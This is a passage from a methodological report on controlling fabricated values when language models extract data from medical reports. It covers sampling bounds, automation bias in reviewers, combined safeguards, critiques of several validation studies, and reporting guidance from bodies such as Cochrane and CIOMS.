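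Tables that people fill in by hand can also contain fabricated values, in the sense used here. The classification by Long and colleagues includes a category for statements that a publication contains facts it does not contain, and they applied it to both people and the model. Elicit reports a randomised trial with 5,100 data points in which its software hallucinated 1.0% of the time, matching experienced human reviewers.

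### What a clean sample shows

Checking every value in a large dataset is too expensive, so researchers check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 filled values and finds no fabrications. If the true fabrication rate is p and the values are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For a sample of n values with no fabrications, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

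A bound of 1% can still allow 100 fabrications in a table with 10,000 filled values. The bound also applies only to the table as a whole. If the 300 values are spread evenly over ten fields, each field contributes 30, and the bound for any one field, such as the outcome, is about 10%.

If the expert finds one fabrication in a sample of 300 values, the upper limit on the fabrication rate rises to about 1.6%, and if the expert finds three, it rises to about 2.6%. Correcting those three improves the table very little, because the unsampled values probably contain fabrications at a similar rate.

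The calculation assumes that one fabricated value doesn't make another more likely, but in practice errors cluster within reports. A PDF may convert badly, or the model may confuse several patients described in the same report. In the endometriosis study, gpt-oss-20b averaged 86% but fell below 65% on a few reports that either had an unusual format or contained many negative and conditional findings.

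Suppose a model fabricates a fifth of the values in one of every 20 reports and none in the rest, so that its overall rate is 1%. If the reviewer checks one value from each of 300 reports, the probability of finding no fabrications is about 5%, as before. If the reviewer instead checks the same number of values by taking 20 from each of 15 reports, that probability is 47%, mainly because all 15 reports may contain no fabrications.

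Statisticians allow for clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of values checked per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. In the example, ρ is about 0.19, so 300 values from 15 reports carry as much information as 65 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 5%. A researcher who does not know ρ can be cautious and count reports instead of values, which gives an upper bound of roughly 3/15, or 20%, for the share of reports with a fabrication.

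Checking a few values from each of many reports gives the tightest bound on fabrication, but finding omissions requires reading whole reports. A practical plan uses two samples, one of filled values from as many reports as possible and one of complete reports for which the reviewer also checks the empty fields.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every fabrication in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half, finding none in 300 independent values gives an upper bound of 2% on the fabrication rate, not 1%.

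### Whether reviewers notice plausible errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues measured it. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

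| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Reviewers of extracted data may similarly confirm dozens of correct ages and drug names before they see a fabricated dose. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) describes a test in which Claude made six errors in 160 items, and only one of the six was a fabrication.

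Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, doctors diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial randomly gave some doctors suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors and gave the others suggestions without errors. About 70% consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

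*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, provides some evidence on the other side. It looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments, and a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. However, these doctors could question the patient themselves, and the trial did not plant errors for them to find. It therefore shows that they did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale, but not that they would have caught a mistake.

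None of these experiments involved extraction. A reviewer who doubts an extracted value such as "5 mg" can search the report for it, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion can only look again at the same ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its answers are harder to verify. Most extracted values are easy to verify, so automation bias should cause less harm here than in diagnosis.

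Fabricated values are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to confirm that the information is missing from the report. Unsupported inferences may be harder still. A neurologist may make the same inference as the model and approve "rest tremor" beside the words "rigidity and tremor", while a reviewer who knows less about parkinsonism might notice that the words do not match. No study cited here tested this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to give clinicians the written rule on inferences along with the draft.

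The same review reports that a model's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A link to the source passage is safer than a paragraph of reasoning because it lets the expert check the answer without being swayed by the model's argument.

### The detectability paradox

In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) had the model Phi-4 write medical reports in English and French from structured data that another model had extracted from real reports. Nine physicians and trainees each read 100 reports, half of them written by people, and judged whether a person or the model had written each one. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trained classifier was right 98% of the time. The researchers conclude that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against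 AI errors.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because it tested only whether experts could recognise an author. A reviewer of extracted data already knows that a model filled in the table, and needs to check whether each value agrees with the report. The classifier would be useless for this check, since it would correctly label every entry as machine-written.

The same experts also scored reports for accuracy against the structured data, with averages between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5. That task is closer to reviewing an extraction. But the scores do not show how many errors the experts overlooked, because the researchers planted none and published no count of those found or missed. The study is good evidence that readers cannot tell from fluent writing that a machine wrote it, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who can check a table against its source.

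### Measuring a reviewer

A project can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Before the review, the researcher replaces some "not reported" entries with plausible values, keeps a list of them, and restores the original entries after it. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as an entry of "rest tremor" supported only by a quote of the word "tremor". An age of 610 is not a fair test because reviewers would spot it too easily.

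If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted fabrications, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. If the same reviewer also corrected eight fabrications produced by the model, an 80% detection rate implies that there were probably about ten, so about two remain in the table. This estimate is rough, but it is more informative than a statement that an expert checked the data.

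### Time saved and errors left

One argument for treating expert review as the decisive safeguard is that no other safeguard can replace it. A schema cannot determine whose outcome a sentence describes, and an automatic auditor needs a person to validate it. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, an overview of studies published since January 2025, found that hallucinations, missing data and errors in complex outcomes remained common, and concluded that human oversight is still essential. The best evidence on how well that oversight works comes from studies that compared a reviewed draft with ordinary human extraction.

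Gartlehner and colleagues ran two processes side by side, one in which a person verified a draft by Claude (versions from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet) and one in which people worked without a model. The adjudicators did not know which process they were judging. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* measured a similar workflow in two reviews. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) randomised the order in which four doctors and a pharmacist worked with and without summaries by OpenAI's o3.

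| Study | Time saved per article | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | median of 41 minutes | 91.0% with the draft, 89.0% without |
| *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT* | 22 minutes | model agreed with human extraction on 91% and 89% of items |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 7.9 minutes (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 17.3) | no errors in either condition |

The last row is weak evidence because only nine tasks used the model's summaries, and finding no errors in nine tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%. The software also passed only the first 10,000 characters of each article to the model, less than half of an average article in the trial, so information in the rest could reach the form only if the clinician read that far. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes an even smaller test, in which two people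 each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected a model's draft for another five. They did better with the draft, but two people are too few to show how other reviewers would do.

The study by Gartlehner and colleagues is much larger, and using Claude's drafts saved time with no measurable loss of accuracy. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with the drafts and 2.7% without them. In the reviewed tables, 99.2% of values were correct, so few fabrications can have remained. The abstract gives no error rate for the drafts before review, so it is unclear whether the reviewers removed many fabrications or had few to remove.

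With about 148 items per study, an error rate of 9.0% after human verification leaves about 13 errors in each study, most commonly missing items. The reviewers were evidently better at confirming the values in the table than at noticing missing ones. It would be worth using some of the 41 minutes saved to check the empty fields.

Case reports are shorter than trial reports, so a draft saves less time on each, and reading the whole text is more often feasible. At ten minutes per report, one person could extract 20 reports blind in under three and a half hours. A few invented outcomes can change the result of a dataset that small, so there is little reason to review it less thoroughly. The 85,961 reports in CaseReportCollective would take more than 14,000 hours at the same pace, so reviewers have to rely on samples.

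## Combining the safeguards and judging the finished dataset

Most projects use several safeguards together, so their combined effect is best judged by how many fabricated values remain in the finished table. Four recent studies tested systems that combine a prompt with a fixed output format, but none used published case reports.

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on pathology and radiology reports from three countries. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (Posta, Figler and colleagues, 2026) tested CIDER on cancer pathology reports. *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* (Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract tumour characteristics and relapse dates from the records of women with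 breast cancer in Moscow. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) filled in the 134-item emergency form from Kaczmarek and colleagues.

| Study | Text | Records scored | Source of the reference answers | Safeguards compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaanderman and colleagues | Dutch, English and Czech reports | 4,060 | one to nine experts per report | six kinds of prompt |
| Posta and colleagues | Hungarian pathology reports | 2,073 | a database that clinical experts had filled in earlier | none |
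| Meretukov and colleagues | Russian patient records | 366 of 7,756 | five oncologists, with a senior oncologist rechecking 37 records | none |
| Zabolotnii | Italian emergency notes and English translations | 80, plus 200 in a hidden test | the form's official answers | filters on four fields |

The experts in these studies supplied answers to compare with the model's. Nobody corrected the model's output before scoring, so none of the four studies measured the error rate of a dataset after expert review.

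### Accuracy figures and empty fields

CIDER runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on an institution's own servers. The prompt combines general rules with a description of each field. The model returns JSON, and software checks it and requests it again if necessary. Posta and colleagues compared the output with a database of patients who had had surgery for confirmed or suspected cancer. The database had many blanks, and the researchers calculated accuracy only for fields that had a value in the database.

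| Field | Accuracy where the database had a value | Blank in the database | Blanks the model filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.5% | 64 | 64 (100%) |
| Year of surgery | 98.1% | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Organ | 95.8% | 187 | 182 (97%) |
| T stage (size and extent of the main tumour) | 95.6% | 1,136 | 713 (63%) |
| N stage (spread to lymph nodes) | 92.4% | 1,588 | 164 (10%) |
| Tumour type | 87.5% | 69 | 42 (61%) |
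| Tumour size | 78.1% | 316 | 289 (91%) |
| All fields | – | 3,366 | 1,460 (43%) |

The accuracy figures cover 11,145 fields but exclude the 3,366 where fabrication was most likely. The model filled in 1,460 of the excluded fields, and these entries make up at least 11.6% of all the values it returned. Posta and colleagues describe these entries as candidate values that still need confirmation.

Many of these values are probably genuine. Staff also overlooked values in the radiotherapy notes that Nachbar and colleagues studied, and CIDER left 90% of the blank N stages empty, so it did not simply fill every gap. The T stages are less certain because in many cancers they depend on tumour size, so the model could have inferred one from a measurement when the pathologist gave no stage. An expert could have tested this by reading 100 of the 713 reports, chosen at random. If all 100 stated the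 T stage that the model gave, the share of unsupported stages would probably be no more than about 3%.

Posta and colleagues suggest that when a report did not state the patient's sex, the model relied on the given name, which usually indicates sex in Hungarian. The result for sex depends on this inference, which would not work for case reports because they normally omit the patient's name.

Meretukov and colleagues put positive and negative examples for each field in their prompt and let the model leave missing values blank. They counted a match when the model and the oncologist both left a field blank, which caused a different problem. Agreement on the date of local relapse was 94.8%, or 347 of 366 patients, but 346 of those matches were pairs of blanks, so the model and the oncologists agreed on an actual date for only one patient. They gave different dates for three others, and for 16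 patients only one side gave a date.

For the date of distant relapse, the model and the oncologists agreed for 88.8% of patients, but in 314 of the 325 matches both had left the date blank. At least one of them gave a date for 52 patients, and the dates matched for 11. The study does not report how many dates came only from the model, which would be possible fabrications, or how many came only from the oncologists, which would be omissions by the model.

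Counting pairs of blanks as agreement seems to have raised the scores for tumour characteristics as well. The study reports 88.0% agreement on tumour grade and 146 patients with a grade from both sides. That percentage fits 322 matches out of 366, while no whole number of matches out of 146 gives 88.0%. The percentages for the other four characteristics also fit only a total of 366. If the total was 366, the two sides disagreed about the grade of 44 patients, and agreement among patients with a grade from at least one side would be between 70% and 77%.

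The researchers next kept only the 2,347 patients with a value for all five characteristics. This is a common way to prepare data for analysis, but it can concentrate fabricated values, because it removes patients whose missing characteristic the model left blank and keeps those for whom the model invented a value. A researcher who needs complete rows should therefore check the rows that remain after filtering, rather than a sample of the original table.

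Meretukov and colleagues limited the effect of the unreliable relapse dates by basing their main conclusions on overall survival. They took the dates of death from structured hospital records instead of the model's output.

### What each safeguard contributes

Spaanderman and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of prompts. They tested a plain instruction, one worked example, three worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, a vote over several reasoning attempts, and a "prompt graph". A prompt graph splits the task into small questions, and earlier answers determine which question comes next. For the invented case report, the question about the type of tremor would come only after an earlier answer established that the patient had one.

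The prompt graph ranked first in 37 of 105 combinations of model and task, three worked examples in 28, and the plain instruction in six. On average, the prompt graph improved on the plain instruction by 12.7%, and the three examples improved on it by 5.1%. These averages appear to cover only the combinations where each method performed best, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

The choice of model mattered little above roughly four billion parameters. General-purpose models averaged 0.77 or 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, except for the smallest group, at or below that size, which averaged 0.57. Three specialised medical models averaged 0.73.

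The study concludes that the better models perform about as well as experts. On English reports of soft-tissue tumours, for example, the best model scored 0.76, while agreement between the human raters was 0.73. This comparison favours the model because its answers were scored against the consensus the raters reached after discussion, while the human figure measures agreement between two individuals who each make mistakes. A fairer test would also score each rater's original answers against that consensus. Because the scores combine fabricated values with other errors, they do not show which prompt best prevented fabrication.

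In StructCore, Zabolotnii's system, a model first condenses the emergency note into a JSON summary with nine headings, such as vital signs and medications. The model is instructed to include only stated facts and not to guess. A program then turns the summary into the 134 answers without using a model, and enters "unknown" for every item the summary does not cover.

With Mistral Large 3, StructCore returned 236 correct and 170 incorrect values on the 80 English notes, and missed 128. The incorrect values amount to less than 2% of the fields with no answer, but 42% of the values returned. With Qwen 3.5, StructCore also returned 236 correct values, but 211 incorrect ones.

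The program also filters four items that were prone to false positives. For example, it accepts "active cancer" only if the summary contains both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy. This prevents it from recording active cancer when a note mentions only screening or a relative's illness.

| Item | Incorrect values without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
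| Active cancer | 18 | 4 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 12 | 5 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 9 | 2 |
| Shortness of breath | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 14 |

Zabolotnii reports that the filters preserved correct values but gives no counts. The paper also reports that the filters affected 3.2 items per note, which would be 256 items over 80 notes, but its table accounts for only 32. The smaller figure is safer to rely on. The study is still the clearest measurement of a single safeguard within a complete system, and it suggests that it is worth writing a few rules for the worst fields.

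Rules can also create unsupported values. StructCore's program infers cardiovascular disease from certain medications, and this rule contributed to 13 incorrect values in the Italian notes. A project that forbids the model from inferring a diagnosis from medication should apply the same restriction to its code.

Other tests on the same form show why researchers need separate texts for development and testing. Sommer and colleagues took their worked examples from the same ten notes they used to compare versions of their system. Unless they left each note out of its own prompt, the model had already seen the correct answers. Their full system's average F1 score across individual items was 0.60 in this comparison and 0.55 on the hidden test. StructCore's score fell less, from 0.65 on the 80 notes to 0.63 on the hidden test.

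A small study of brain surgery, *Integrating GPT-4o Into Data Mining in Neurosurgery* (2026), had stronger reference answers. Two neurosurgeons extracted the data for ten patients before seeing GPT-4o's output, and a third settled their disagreements. The model recorded a complication during surgery for five patients who had none, each time naming facial palsy. All five errors disappeared after the researchers defined a complication in the prompt as damage to major blood vessels or nerves. However, they tested the new prompt on the same ten patients they had used to adjust it. None of those patients had a true complication, so the test could not show whether the narrower definition would make the model miss one.

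### How many fabricated values remain

No study has followed fabricated values through every safeguard, so these numbers are only illustrative. A researcher extracts 20 fields from each of 100 case reports, for a total of 2,000. The reports give no value for 800 of these fields, and the model fabricates a value for 40 of them (5%). A source check catches 20 of the fabricated values, and a reviewer then looks for the other 20.

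| | If the reviewer catches 70% | If the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated by the model | 40 | 40 |
| Left after the source check | 20 | 20 |
| Left after the review | 6 | 14 |

Suppose the researcher has measured the reviewer's catch rate separately and found it to be 70%. The researcher can multiply the two miss rates, 50% and 30%, only if the reviewer is as good at finding fabrications that pass the source check as at finding the others. In that case, 15% of the 40 fabrications, or six, would remain.

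That is unlikely, because the source check removes the errors that are easiest to spot, such as a dose with an invented quotation, and leaves those with genuine quotations. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, the reviewer may catch only 30% of them, leaving 14.

Even if the researcher measures both rates correctly on the same 40 fabrications, anywhere from zero to 12 can remain. A reviewer who catches 70% of the 40 finds 28. If these include all 20 that the source check also catches, the reviewer adds only eight and 12 remain, but if they include all 20 that the source check misses, none remain. Multiplying the two miss rates gives six because it assumes that the checks fail independently. A remainder of 14 is outside the range, so it would mean that the researcher had measured the 70% on easier errors than those in the table.

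The safeguards can also affect each other. A reviewer who knows that software has already checked every quotation may read less carefully. A stricter prompt may mainly prevent fabrications that the source check would have caught anyway, and so change the final table very little.

The distribution of the remaining errors matters as much as their number. If a dataset of 100 patients has 14 fabrications spread evenly over 20 fields, each field has fewer than one on average. If all 14 are in the outcome field, 14 of the 100 patients have an invented outcome.

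Testing the whole system at once avoids these problems. The researcher plants realistic fabrications in the model's output before the source check and counts how many remain after the review. To estimate the errors in the real table, someone who has not seen it extracts the data again from a random sample of reports. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. In a table with about 1,200 filled fields, a sample of 300 fields would contain an average of 1.5 fabrications if six remained in the table and 3.5 if 14 remained, a difference too small to tell the two cases apart. For a dataset of 100 reports, it would be better for someone to extract the most important field again for every patient.

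### What the methods section should state

A reader can judge whether a project controlled fabrication if its methods section answers six questions:

1. **Definitions:** What does each field mean, which inferences are acceptable, and what does the model enter when a value is missing?
2. **Model and format:** Which model version, settings, prompt and schema did the researchers use, and did software enforce the schema?
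3. **Automatic checks:** What did software compare with the source, and what happened to the values it flagged?
4. **Human review:** Who checked how many fields and reports, did they see the model's answers first, and did they check empty fields?
5. **Test data:** Did the researchers test the system on reports that they had not used to write the prompt?
6. **Remaining errors:** How many fabricated values and omissions did they find in the final data, out of how many absent and stated fields?

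CIDER is a useful test of this list, because Posta and colleagues report their methods in more detail than many similar studies.

| Question | What the CIDER study reports |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Field descriptions in an appendix and an optional "NA" for missing values. Inference from names comes up only as an explanation of the results. |
| Model and format | The exact model, the temperatures and the system prompt. It is unclear whether constrained decoding was on during the test. |
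| Automatic checks | Software checked the form of the JSON. The study describes no check of values against the reports. |
| Human review | Experts had filled in the reference database. Nobody verified the 1,460 values that the model added. |
| Test data | The test used every eligible report in the database, so any report that helped the developers write the prompt was also in the test. |
| Remaining errors | Accuracy for each field, with its denominator, but no count of fabrications or omissions. |

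The study therefore gives good evidence that CIDER usually agrees with the database when the database has a value, but almost no evidence about how often CIDER fabricates a value when the report has none.

Some studies report less evidence of accuracy. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that processed 1,800 prostate MRI reports with a 100% completion rate and checked every output against a schema. The paper does not measure accuracy on these reports and relies on two earlier studies by the same group, one of which found a median accuracy of 98.1% across fields in 424 reports. It defines a field's completeness as the share of reports for which the system returned a value other than null, so a model that fabricated every missing value would score 100%.

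### Current guidance

The most relevant guidance for reviews of case reports comes from four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews, including Cochrane. Under their joint position statement (Flemyng, 2025), review authors remain responsible for any AI they use and must declare it if it extracts data. They should report the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it is suitable, its limitations, and any financial or other interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts, outputs and code, and describe how they verified the output.

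The statement covers much of the list above and adds the useful requirements that authors justify their use of AI in the protocol, before they begin, and disclose conflicts of interest. But it does not require a count of fabricated values or omissions, so "two authors checked the output" could be accepted as a description of verification.

The statement is based on RAISE, a set of recommendations for using AI responsibly in such reviews, which includes separate guidance on performance measures for AI tools. RAISE is still changing. According to slides on the National Academies website, its authors posted a second version as three papers in the summer of 2025, have updated it twice since, and have submitted it to a journal. Flemyng advises review authors to use the latest version.

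TRIPOD-LLM is a general reporting guideline for medical studies of language models. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, drew on it and five other frameworks to assess 83 studies of drug safety. Their 15 questions cover seven areas: data quality, task definition, model transparency, evaluation design, comparators, outcome reporting, and validity outside the original setting. The last area was a common weakness in these studies. It matters a lot for a tool that other hospitals will use, but less for a single dataset of case reports, as long as the researcher tests the system on a sample of those reports.

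In the same review, the authors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help format their own table of study data, among other tasks, and state that they checked its output against the source articles. They did not keep a complete record of the prompts and outputs, so readers have only this general statement and cannot find out what the model got wrong or how much the authors corrected.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which issues guidance on drug safety, pays more attention to how an organisation should respond to errors. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) recommends setting performance measures and acceptance criteria in advance, taking into account how well people do the same task. Human review should be extensive at first and can decrease as evidence of good performance accumulates. If performance falls below the criteria, people should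 check more or all of the output until it recovers. CIOMS warns that human review does not guarantee accuracy, and suggests planting simulated errors in a training environment to counter automation bias.

CIOMS wrote this for companies and regulators that process reports continuously, but acceptance criteria would also suit a one-off dataset. For the 100 case reports, the researcher could decide before extraction that a second, blind extraction of all 100 outcomes must find no more than two fabricated values. If it finds more, people extract the outcome field again by hand, and the paper reports the criterion and the result.
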